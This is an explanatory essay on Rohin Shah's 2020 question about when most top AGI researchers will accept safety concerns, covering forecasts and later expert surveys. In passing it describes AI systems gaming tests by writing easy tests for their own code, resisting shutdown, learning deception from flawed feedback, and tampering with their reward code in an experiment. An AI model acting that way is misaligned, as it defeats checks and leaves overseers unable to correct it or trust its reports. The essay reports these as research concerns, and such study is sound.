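# When will a majority of top AI researchers accept safety concerns? Base rates, preference cascades and AI winters in a forecast of expert opinion

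## What exactly is being forecast, and why does it matter?

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Part of the field concerns systems far more capable than any person. Nobody has built one yet, and many researchers in this part of the field think nobody should until certain technical problems are solved. In 2020, many AI researchers outside the field had either rejected this argument or never looked at it. A forecaster can estimate whether and when they will accept it without deciding who is right about the danger, because the forecast is about what people believe.

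Rohin Shah gave the question a precise form in July 2020. The short version is "When will a majority of AGI researchers agree with safety concerns?" Shah was then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*; he now heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. Ought, a research group interested in how people can delegate reasoning to others, posted his question on the forum LessWrong as a small forecasting competition.

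AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligent AGI would outdo the best humans in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses similar definitions, placing AGI at roughly the level of the median human and superintelligence at superhuman ability across virtually all tasks. OpenAI instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites that definition alongside a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on another test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Expert surveys often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) defines as systems able to carry out most human professions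 at least as well as a typical human. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says the field still lacks clarity about how to define and measure general intelligence. The definition matters to Shah's question because somebody has to decide which researchers do work "related to AGI".

### The interviews and the fraction

Shah imagined talking to every top AI researcher once a year. He would not explain safety to them. He would find out what they already believed, perhaps steering the conversation towards the safety community's concerns, and afterwards mark each person yes or no on three points:

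1. Is this researcher's work related to AGI? (Work on AGI safety counts.)
2. Does the researcher broadly understand the main concerns of the safety community?
3. Does the researcher agree that there is at least one concern which we have not yet solved, and that we should not build superintelligent AGI until we do?

"Top" means the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia, a cutoff that Shah called somewhat arbitrary. The group is also hard to identify because companies seldom publish individual salaries. Citations accumulate over a career, so the academic half skews older. Nobody has held the interviews, so any answer must rely on indirect evidence. Shah asked competitors to interpret the set-up sensibly and ruled out the objection that his survey would annoy researchers into opposing safety.

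The quantity to forecast is the fraction

(Yes, Yes, Yes) / (Yes, any, any)

or, in words, the share of top AGI-related researchers who both understand the concerns and agree that superintelligent AGI should wait. "Acceptance" is a convenient name for passing both of those tests. Shah's question asks when the share will first reach one half.

Suppose that 1,200 of the 2,000 researchers do AGI-related work, that 700 of those understand the main concerns, and that 560 of the 700 also agree with them. The fraction is 560/1,200, or 47%, which is 40 people short of half. Dividing by 700 instead gives 80%, which is the rate of agreement among only those who understand the concerns. One competitor in Ought's thread made this mistake at first. Working from a list of the 20 most-cited AI researchers, the competitor judged that about nine might qualify and guessed that seven of the nine would agree.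 The competitor then noticed that researchers who don't understand the concerns still count in the denominator, and lowered the estimate to between a quarter and a third.

The first test can change the result as much as the other two. Another competitor reported that researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal, were much more willing to agree with safety concerns than researchers who worked on language. Removing 300 of the less receptive people from the example, 30 of whom accept, changes the fraction to 530/900, or 59%, which is a majority even though nobody has changed their mind. Shah said that he reads "AGI-related" broadly, which includes the less receptive researchers and makes the threshold harder to reach.

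Under the third test, a researcher who understands every concern but believes the field has solved them all counts as a "no", so good progress on safety could lower the fraction. If the fraction never reaches one half, the answer is recorded as "after 2100", whether superintelligent AGI has killed everyone or has turned out so benevolent that the concerns look mistaken, so a late date doesn't tell us how badly things went.

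### The three concerns

In 2020 Shah would have looked for an understanding of three things: reward gaming, instrumental convergence and the challenges of value learning.

Reward gaming, now more often called specification gaming or reward hacking, is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", according to a definition quoted in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Shah gave the example of an AI system that has to write a program and the tests for it. The system can write tests that are very easy to pass, and then a program that passes them.

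Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources. A system whose only aim is to finish a long calculation has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't finish if they do. Shah pointed out in the interview that a well-behaved system would take many such steps too, since most of them are useful whatever the goal. They become dangerous when the goal is both ambitious and wrong.

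Value learning means getting a machine to infer what people want from their actions and words. Both are poor guides, so a system that relies on actions might see a smoker repeatedly fail to quit and conclude that he wants to smoke. Human ratings of an AI system's work have a similar weakness, because a rater who misses a mistake rewards it. Shah agreed with his interviewer that inaccurate feedback could fairly easily train a system to deceive.

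The evidence for these concerns is uneven. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind position paper with about 30 authors, calls specification gaming very common and cites examples from many types of AI system. The 2023 review, however, quotes the view that the evidence for power-seeking, which instrumental convergence predicts, is weaker and depends on more extrapolation. It is therefore unsurprising that a commenter in 2020 thought a clear majority of AGI researchers could already talk coherently about reward gaming. Shah found that plausible but replied that his question covered all three concerns.

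He left two well-known concerns off the list. One was wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal, because he was not convinced that it was a problem. The other was inner alignment, the worry that training may instil a goal other than the intended one, because safety researchers had not themselves agreed on its importance. The second omission is now out of date. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gave examples of deep learning systems that competently pursue the wrong goal even though their designers specified the right one. The 2025 DeepMind paper names goal misgeneralization as one of only two possible sources of misalignment, the other being specification gaming. Wireheading also looks less remote than it did. The same paper describes an experiment in which AI systems, trained where minor gaming was possible, occasionally went on to tamper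 with their own code to change their reward.

The second test refers to "the main concerns of the safety community" as they stand in the year of the interview. An interviewer in 2026 would presumably ask about more concerns than Shah had in mind, so someone who passed in 2020 could fail now with the same knowledge.

The standard is modest. Rachbach (2020), who worked at Ought, guessed in the competition thread that a researcher entirely new to safety could meet it with 30 minutes of reading. Shah thought it might take an hour, and he did not require anyone to describe a concrete disaster. But he thought few researchers would be motivated to do the reading, or would find the right hour's worth in a field with "a thousand blog posts".

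### Acceptance and weaker attitudes

Acceptance is easy to confuse with other attitudes that researchers express more often. A person can call AI risky because of unemployment or autonomous weapons and know nothing about value learning. Shah thought many people favour care by default with very important technologies, and so will say "safety is important" without much idea why. When a commenter offered him survey figures on researchers' worries, he answered that this sort of evidence did not really address what he wanted to know.

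Wanting more safety research falls short for another reason. The third test requires the solution to come before the machine, but one can fund safety research and build at full speed in the same year.

The third test is about what people ought to do, and a researcher's probability of extinction doesn't determine their answer. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% may think that ample reason to wait, while another who puts it at 20% may see no point in waiting because a rival would go ahead. In 2026 Shah thought catastrophic misalignment was plausible but didn't expect it by default, and someone with that view can pass the third test without contradiction.

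Acceptance also does not imply support for a pause. The third test allows any AI development short of superintelligence, including human-level AGI. When asked in the 80,000 Hours interview why he did not prioritise slowing AI down, Shah said that the right approach was to find out whether each next step of scaling is safe, and that he thinks it is for now. Someone could also favour a pause to protect jobs and still fail the test of understanding. Published surveys mostly measure attitudes like these, so they provide only indirect evidence on Shah's question.

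### What counts as building?

The sharpest criticism of the wording came from a commenter who asked what "build superintelligent AGI" covers. It could mean anything from foundational theory that might someday help build AGI to the last phase of training a working system. The commenter expected close to 0% agreement on the first reading, because a researcher who does any non-safety work related to AGI would have to either fail the third test or admit to being irresponsible. On the second reading, the commenter hoped that well over half already agreed. Almost any researcher can decide that their current work is not yet "building", and so can agree that safety comes first while leaving it for later.

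Rachbach asked Shah about a researcher who sees unsolved problems but wants to move forward cautiously on systems that look more and more like AGI. Shah answered "Probably a Yes?" and said he had in mind something like "finishing the final phase of training on a fully functional AGI implementation". He added that he might press such a person with a clearer hypothetical, asking whether a team should go ahead with a particular training run if it believes the run would produce AGI.

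Shah thereby settles what the words mean, but he also concedes most of the commenter's point. Under his reading, a researcher gives up very little by agreeing, at least while the final training run seems far away. Another commenter argued on similar grounds that anyone who grants that the problems exist will agree "for free" to fix them first, because most AGI researchers expect the fixing to happen anyway. Shah was less optimistic, but he agreed that understanding was the bigger of the two obstacles. A researcher whose employer is about to start the final training run would give up more by agreeing, so an interviewer could learn much more from a "yes" at that point.

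### Why researchers' opinion matters

Shah asked because any realistic plan in which people deploy an AI system knowing they have dealt with some risk seems to him to need a degree of consensus among prestigious AI researchers that the risk was real. A company that adopts a safer technique has to "pay the alignment tax", the extra burden of doing things safely. Its decision-makers will do so only if they believe it necessary, and their views come in large part from the company's senior researchers. A government considering AI regulation will probably defer to prestigious experts. Shah added that the agreement of AGI researchers alone might be enough, because a company that knows it can build AGI will probably ignore people who think it impossible. The forecast therefore uses AGI researchers as its denominator.

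Others in the field share the general idea. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety experts, found that "spreading a safety mindset through AI research" was among the answers respondents stressed most when asked how AI safety might prevent disaster. Shah's account of his present job also fits the company route fairly well. His team at Google DeepMind can't veto a launch, so it has to rely on persuasion. It gives advice, and his manager can pass a recommendation up the line, but the chief executive can overrule it.

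The same interview also contains reasons not to overstate the importance of expert opinion. Shah describes a model such as Google's Gemini as the product of perhaps a hundred constraints that interfere with one another, so a company that cares about safety can still act on only a few safety measures at a time. Agreement among researchers would not remove that limit. The US and British governments now have technical institutes that work with AI companies and inform politicians directly, which probably makes governments less dependent on famous researchers than Shah assumed in 2020. Still, when asked about a global pause, Shah said that by far the biggest bottleneck was that people do not agree that AI is going to take over the world.

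Shah also wrote in 2020 that he was less interested in the date itself than in better models of what influences it.

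## What did forecasters say in 2020, and how did they reason?

Shah gave himself about 30 minutes to write down his own initial forecast, or prior, before the competition opened. He planned to spend another two to five hours revising it into a posterior after reading the comments. He drew the prior in Elicit, a tool from Ought for spreading probability over a range of dates. He also explained where his numbers came from, so readers can rebuild the forecast and see which assumptions matter most.

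### Shah's prior

He first considered whether interviews held in 2020 would find a majority. He thought this very unlikely, so he gave it a probability of 0.1% and ignored it from then on.

Shah imagined that a majority would form after a "warning shot", a visible failure or demonstration that makes a danger vivid before the worst harm is possible. An excellent paper, or a series of papers and incidents, might have the same effect. Influential people in AI would start to take safety seriously, and their concern would spread to the rest of the field over the next few years. Shah later added that he had pictured compelling demonstrations rather than reasoned debate, and that the demonstrations might have little to do with the actual reasons for worry.

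His median estimate for the arrival of "roughly human-level reasoning" was 20 years away, around 2040. He expected warning shots a few years earlier, and gave only about a 1% chance that a system such as GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, would produce one in the next year. He expected consensus 1 to 10 years after the first warning shot. He cited two precedents for the faster end of that range: the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he thought had had fairly large effects, and the speed with which fairness and bias became mainstream topics in AI. He said he would have liked more examples.

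Shah expected the warning shot a few years before human-level reasoning and the consensus a few years after the warning shot. These two adjustments roughly cancel, so his median for a majority was also about 20 years. He noted that the majority could form even after human-level AI exists, since AI researchers might still have jobs and could change their minds.

Shah next considered how a majority might never form. He gave a 10% chance that no significant warning shot would come before superintelligent AI, either because AI improves too quickly ("fast takeoff") or because safety techniques prevent any alarming failure in weaker systems and then stop working on AGI. He gave another 15% to social failures, in which too few people change their minds, consensus takes forever, or the 2,000 researchers he had chosen don't pay attention. Together these make 25% for "never". A further 10% covered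 AGI or warning shots not arriving before 2100, the safety community disappearing by then, and similar possibilities. He counted this 10% as "late" rather than "never". That seems odd for the case where the safety community disappears, but the question puts both outcomes in the same category.

If "never" gets 25%, "at some point" gets 75%. A median of 20 years for those cases means half of the 75%, or about 37%, should fall before 2040. Shah rounded this to 35%, which left 30% for the rest of the century.

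| When a majority first accepts the concerns | Shah's prior |
|---|---|
| By 2040 | about 35% |
| 2040 to 2100 | about 30% |
| After 2100 | about 10% |
| Never | about 25% |

The 20-year median applies only to futures in which a majority forms at some point. Across all futures, Shah's prior gives 35% by 2040 and 65% by 2100, so it reaches 50% somewhere between those years. The exact date depends on the shape of the curve, which Shah adjusted until it "looked vaguely lognormal", with an early peak and a long, slowly declining tail. A lognormal curve fitted to his round numbers crosses 50% in about 2056. "About 20 years" and "about 36 years" are therefore both fair summaries of the forecast, as long as it is clear that the first assumes a majority eventually forms and the second does not.

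The prior is also mostly a forecast about technology. Shah's main estimate of how long researchers take to change their minds is 1 to 10 years, and he based the rest of the timing on his expectations about AI. On this account, if human-level reasoning comes ten years sooner, the majority also comes about ten years sooner. But faster progress could also leave less time between the first warning shot and superintelligent AI, which would raise the chance of "never".

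Shah also put a 15% chance on the field staying unconvinced for social reasons. He thought there was a 90% chance of avoiding the futures in which superintelligent AI arrives without a warning shot, so within that 90% the chance of social failure was one in six. That is a fairly confident estimate to base on two precedents.

### Was there already a majority?

Commenters questioned the 0.1%. One had tested their own judgement and found that when they would be "very surprised" to be wrong, they were right about 95% of the time. This commenter doubted that Shah had enough information to justify 99.9%. Shah agreed that the figure was "way too confident". He had meant to put 1% on a majority already existing and didn't know how 0.1% had got into his reasoning.

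Several people thought that even 1% was much too low. One pointed out that the question concerns AGI researchers, which excludes most mainstream AI researchers, including many of those journalists quote most often. Shah's impression of what "AI researchers" would say might therefore be a poor guide to what AGI researchers would say. The same commenter warned him against the common tendency to assume that outsiders are ignorant.

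Others looked for data. One cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of 72 people who had attended AGI workshops, 36% of whom expected human-level machine intelligence to be bad or extremely bad for humanity on balance. The same commenter cited Seth Baum's 2017 count of 45 AGI projects, which found 12 actively working on safety, 3 that acknowledged the issue without dedicated work, 2 that dismissed it, and 28 that had stated no position. Shah doubted that either the survey respondents or the AGI projects overlapped much with his top 2,000. Baum's count also leaves the majority view unknown, since the 28 projects with no stated position could decide it either way.

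Jacob Pfau made the boldest estimate, a 65% chance that the threshold would be met within the first couple of years. He based it on his count of 7 in 9 among the most-cited researchers. If those 9 had been a random sample and his guesses had been correct, a majority in the whole group would have been about 95% likely (assuming no prior information about the share). Pfau knew that neither condition held. He lowered his estimate because he thought academics were probably more safety-conscious than people in industry, and because much of his count was guesswork.

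After noticing his mistake about the denominator, Pfau started again. He put 75% on Shah interpreting "AGI-related" broadly enough to include, for example, the people who built GPT-3. He then guessed that 33% of the group would pass both tests, assuming that prominent researchers were twice as likely as others to have read about safety, and lowered this to 25% because he thought industry was less concerned. He still felt that 50% was not far off, but he no longer had an argument that the field had already reached it.

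He singled out prominent researchers because people keep asking them about AI safety, which gives them an incentive to read up on it. Shah had not thought of this and expected the effect to be small, but it moved him slightly towards an earlier date.

Pfau's error hid the harder of Shah's two tests, which is whether researchers understand the concerns. Even if 7 in 9 of those who understand the concerns also agree with them, about 64% of the whole group must understand them before the fraction reaches one half (0.64 × 7/9 ≈ 0.5). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 70% said that one of the central arguments for AI risk pointed to at least a moderately important problem. An intern at Ought took this as evidence of agreement but was very uncertain how many researchers would pass the test of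 understanding. Like Shah, the intern considered that test the likelier bottleneck.

Rachbach fell in between, giving a 25% chance that the condition was already met. He thought the required understanding was easy to acquire, but guessed most AI researchers in 2020 had no idea what the concrete concerns were. He also had the impression that many strongly disliked any suggestion that safety should slow AI research. The intern gave 8%. The spread from 0.1% to 25% is very wide for a question about the present, which suggests the participants had little direct knowledge of what top researchers believed.

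### How soon could a majority form?

Pfau also disagreed with Shah about the shape of the curve over the next 10 to 15 years. He thought each year had a roughly independent chance of an event that would tip opinion, such as a keynote on AI safety at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, or a YouTube recommendation algorithm going badly wrong for a while. If that chance is the same every year, the date follows a geometric distribution, in which the first year is the most likely and each later year is a little less likely than the one before.

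The choice between a constant yearly chance and a lognormal curve makes a large difference in the short run. Suppose that a majority forms at some point with 75% probability and that the median for those cases is 20 years, as in Shah's prior. A constant yearly chance then gives about a 5% probability of a majority within the first two years, compared with about 1.5% under the lognormal curve. Shah rejected the constant yearly chance because building consensus takes time, so the probability should start near zero and climb. He also thought that reaching 50% would probably require a warning shot of some significance, and that 2020's AI systems were not capable enough to produce one.

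Another participant added two percentage points to the probability for the next two years and seven to the probability for 2023 to 2032. They reasoned that 50% is a low bar, that researchers only have to endorse the concerns, not act on them, that there would be plenty of public discussion, and that younger researchers seem more worried than older ones. Shah had already allowed for all but the last reason. The participant saw a weakness in that reason, because many of the top researchers in ten years might already have been active in 2020.

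This was a common problem in the thread. Shah found it hard to update on an argument he had already considered, because hearing it again did not tell him how much weight to give it. He said it would have helped more if commenters had attached a probability to each argument. Many of the remaining comments were about the longer run. They discussed a possible sudden cascade of opinion, resistance in subfields such as language research, a possible new AI winter, and Laplace's rule, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

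### Ways of not getting there by 2100

Rachbach took the opposite end of the forecast and asked how likely it was that the condition would still be unmet in 2100. He listed five reasons and said that they could overlap:

- a global catastrophe, such as human extinction or the end of civilization, leaves nobody thinking about AI safety (50%);
- AGI succeeds although the condition is never met (30%);
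- some other reason (20%);
- a paradigm shift makes the concerns irrelevant, for instance because most people become convinced that AGI is impossible (10%);
- a majority forms, but after 2100, mainly because AI progress is slow (5%).

Rachbach's overall figure was 60%, compared with 35% in Shah's prior. The probabilities he gave for the individual items add up to 115%, and if the items were independent, the chance that at least one occurs would be about 76%. For that chance to be only 60%, the items would have to overlap heavily, yet it is hard to see how civilization could end before anyone accepts the concerns and AGI could also succeed. The list makes more sense if he meant the figures as rough shares of the 60%, which would put the probability of a catastrophe at around 30%.

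Shah read the 50% as a plain probability and thought it much too high. He put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind, before AGI and before 2100, at around 10%, but still moved some probability to "after 2100 or never" in response. His prior had no separate entry for a catastrophe unrelated to AI, so the list arguably included something he had left out, even if his low estimate is right.

### The posterior

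Ought reported two main changes in Shah's final distribution. The probability that a majority already existed rose from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability of "after 2100 or never" rose from 35% to 40%. Ought described the result as more uncertain and a bit more optimistic than the prior.

Shah expressed uncertainty by moving probability from the middle of the distribution to both ends, which lowered the probability of a majority forming between 2020 and 2100 from about 65% to 57%.

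The optimism is less obvious, because the chance of a majority by 2100 is 60% with the 3% included, which is lower than before. Shah had become slightly more pessimistic about whether it would happen this century, so the optimism has to be about how soon it would happen if it did. For example, if he hypothetically raised the probability of a majority by 2040 from 35% to 38%, a majority that formed by 2100 would have a 63% chance of forming by 2040, compared with 54% under the prior.

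The competitors mostly failed to anticipate this. Ethan Perez's entry came closest to Shah's posterior. He multiplied the probability for 2020 to 2022 by four, raised it by 15 to 20% for the years up to 2040, and cut it by 10% for everything later, including "after 2100 or never". He mainly assumed that Shah would not change his mind very much and would move toward the most popular comments. Perez thought Shah's dates were about five years too early, but he was trying to predict Shah rather than the field. He won partly because he cut the "after 2100 or never" share by less than the other entrants did, while Shah increased it. People who read the same thread as Shah saw the optimistic comments and gave too little weight to the pessimistic ones.

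### The November 2020 poll

Four months later, *AGI Predictions* (2020), a LessWrong post, opened the question to a wider group. It collected questions on which the forum's readers disagreed and let any reader click on a probability for each. One was whether more than 50% of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns by 2030, with agreement defined by Shah's two tests.

One commenter, drawing on their own research, thought that AGI researchers "mostly already do" agree but describe the concerns differently and care about different time frames. Someone replied that the definition was stronger than it looked, which explained the low estimates. Both may have been right. A researcher who worries about the same failures in other terms might well pass if Shah interviewed them, since he would be checking their understanding and not their vocabulary, but one who worries only about the near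 term could easily fail because the test is about superintelligent AGI.

Low estimates would agree with Shah's view, since the lognormal curve fitted to his prior gives a little under 20% by 2030. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the readers who answered belonged to the same community that held the July competition. They could also see other people's names and predictions before entering their own, and a commenter on *AGI Predictions* worried that this would influence the answers.

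The same set of questions included one on whether an existential catastrophe would happen before anyone builds AGI. One participant, who said they had tried not to be swayed by other people's predictions, answered 1%. Existential catastrophe is a narrower category than the one Rachbach had in mind, but the definition alone can't explain the gap between 1% and 50%, or even 30%. Forecasters therefore disagreed about as much on how a majority might fail to form as on whether one already existed.

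## What do surveys show AI researchers believe now?

Forecasters have far more data on researchers' beliefs than they had in 2020. Several thousand AI researchers have given a probability that AI will cause human extinction or something close to it, and several hundred have said how much they know about AI safety. But nobody has applied both of Shah's tests to the same people, so forecasters have to get evidence about understanding from some surveys and about agreement from others.

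### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI, which the research project AI Impacts has run four times under Katja Grace. Each round surveys people who recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and the later two added three conferences and a journal. AI Impacts has kept most of the questions nearly identical, so the answers can be compared over time.

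| Round | When researchers answered | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or a similar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about the chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other three come from a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. AI Impacts released the 2024 round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, so the newest figures in the series are almost two years old. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts then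 removed those it had invited by mistake.

The median doubled in 14 months, but opinion probably didn't change much. The mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and many say exactly 5% or 10%. The median can therefore jump from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from just 48% to 51%.

The share of respondents above a threshold is a steadier measure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. In 2024 the share was 51% for all three wordings of the extinction question combined, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. Concern probably grew, but by much less than a factor of two.

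Researchers' answers also vary widely around the median. Among the 1,321 researchers who received the general extinction question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). In the same year, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

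Two ESPAI questions come closer to Shah's third test than a probability of extinction does. One asks how much priority AI safety research should have. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted it to have more, and in 2024, 72% did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a separate team's 2019 survey of 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, in which 68% wanted more priority for safety. If the surveys are comparable, most of the increase happened before Shah asked his question, and the share rose about four points over the next five years, which included the release of ChatGPT. Most researchers have wanted more safety research since at least 2019, but that falls well short of acceptance.

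ESPAI also asks which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" had risen from 5% to 9%. These answers are only weak evidence about agreement on the third test, which concerns only superintelligent AGI rather than AI development in general.

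The dates that researchers expect have changed more than their views on risk. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. In 2020, the safety researcher Shah had a median of around 2040 for roughly human-level reasoning. The typical respondent's timeline is now close to that, which weakens the argument that the danger is too distant to matter.

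### A poll from October 2026

Nearly all the survey evidence predates the security incidents and public warnings of summer 2026. One exception is a small poll by Cybernews, an online publication that covers cybersecurity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes it as an online survey of 103 people, held from 1 to 9 October 2026. Respondents had published or contributed to papers, including preprints, on AI and machine learning. This requirement is much looser than publication at one of ESPAI's six venues, and looser still compared with Shah's list of the best-paid and most-cited researchers.

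Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% of the poll's 103 respondents wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred the current pace. About 55% therefore wanted a slowdown or a halt, but the margin of error is about ten points either way even for a perfectly random sample, so the poll can't establish that a majority of researchers wants to slow down. Opinion may have moved since 2024, when 34% preferred a slower pace, but the 55% isn't directly comparable because the two surveys asked different people to choose from different options.

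In the same poll, however, a little over 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, which is a worse outcome than most catastrophes. The samples are too different, and one of them too small, to show that concern has fallen, but the comparison also gives no sign that the summer produced an obvious jump in researchers' stated probabilities.

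The poll doesn't test respondents' understanding, but it does show which dangers worry them most. When Cybernews asked about the main danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named malicious use, such as cyberattacks, disinformation or biological weapons. Another 28.2% named structural effects, such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose alignment problems, in which a system pursues goals that its designers did not intend. All three of Shah's concerns are alignment problems, so much of the poll's support for slowing down may come from other worries.

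### How much do researchers know about AI safety?

There are fewer surveys of how well researchers understand AI safety, and they are smaller. In the 2019 survey, researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety on a five-point scale, from "first time hearing of the concept" to having worked on the topic. On average, they reported moderate familiarity. But the survey described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions. A specialist in making image classifiers robust to noise could honestly report high familiarity without having encountered the argument that a system might resist being switched off.

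ESPAI includes a question on how much thought respondents have given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. In 2023, only 10.3% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives separate results for respondents who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group.

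This result is good evidence for AI Impacts' claim that safety enthusiasts aren't responsible for the headline number, but it makes that number less useful for Shah's purposes. If people who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, a researcher's 5% doesn't show that the researcher knows the arguments. It could express general caution about a powerful technology, which is the attitude Shah wanted to exclude.

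The most direct evidence on understanding comes from Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed 111 AI experts on whether they had heard of particular safety concepts and how they responded to safety arguments. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the three concerns on Shah's list, yet 78% agreed or strongly agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of the experts therefore agreed that concern was warranted without having heard the term for one of the main reasons for it.

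With 111 respondents, the 21% figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way. It is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because some of the 21% had probably heard the term but could not have explained it, and some of the other 79% surely understood the idea well enough to pass that part of Shah's interview. His test also covers reward gaming and value learning.

The experts Field surveyed fell into two broad groups, one of which saw AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with safety concepts. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, agreement should spread as more researchers come to understand the arguments. If the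 second is right, the researchers who already understand them are unusually receptive, and the next ones to learn them will be harder to convince.

### Why do the surveys seem to conflict?

In 2025 Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published *Visions, Values, Voices*, a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Asked to describe their main concern in their own words, just 3% of respondents named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In ESPAI's 2024 round, half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similar outcome. People have cited each survey as evidence that the other is misleading.

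Most of the conflict arises because the UCL question ranks concerns, while the ESPAI question rates a single one. A researcher who thinks that AI has a 10% chance of eventually ending civilization and is certain to flood the internet with false information this year might well name misinformation as the main concern. ESPAI's respondents order their concerns in much the same way. In 2024, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. If AI Impacts had let each respondent name only one concern, existential risk might have been named about as rarely as it was in the UCL survey.

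Neither result settles Shah's question. The UCL figure of 3% measures which danger comes to mind first, and a researcher who puts misinformation first can still pass both of Shah's tests. The figure therefore doesn't show that 97% of researchers reject the concerns.

Answers vary with wording even within a single survey. AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Some estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". Others estimated the probability of the same outcome from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, but in 2023 the median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. Describing how a disaster might happen seems to make it easier to imagine, and people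 then consider it more likely.

Answers on less emotive subjects are also inconsistent. The 2024 respondents put the 50% date for machines that can do every *task* at 2042, but for machines that can do every *occupation* at 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together. How the question was asked had an even larger effect in a study that AI Impacts cites as a possible objection to its own results. Its respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those from an ordinary percentage question.

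AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally round to 0% or 1% than write 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers, whereas we would expect lower ones if careful thought usually exposed the mistake. These replies make it unlikely that 5% is just a clumsy way of writing "practically zero", but the figure is still imprecise, and AI Impacts itself says that its respondents' forecasts should be treated as rough estimates.

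Some surveys also use "catastrophe" for events much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 international experts on 24 AI risks. The study took place in late 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Assuming business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but their examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of $100 billion. They rated how serious the risks are, so the result isn't evidence about either of Shah's tests.

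### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has criticised ESPAI more fundamentally. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that the questions take the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and that asking them promotes the idea that AI is such a threat. He also complained that some questions require respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which many AI researchers doubt. AI Impacts invited him to take part in the 2023 round, but he declined after reading the questions.

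The complaint about assumptions is easier to check. ESPAI's question about "extremely bad" outcomes does ask respondents to suppose that human-level machine intelligence will exist, but the general extinction question asks only for the chance that future AI advances will cause that outcome. A person who thinks human-level AI is impossible can enter a very small number. Both questions had a median of 5% in 2023, so the assumption doesn't appear to have raised the typical answer.

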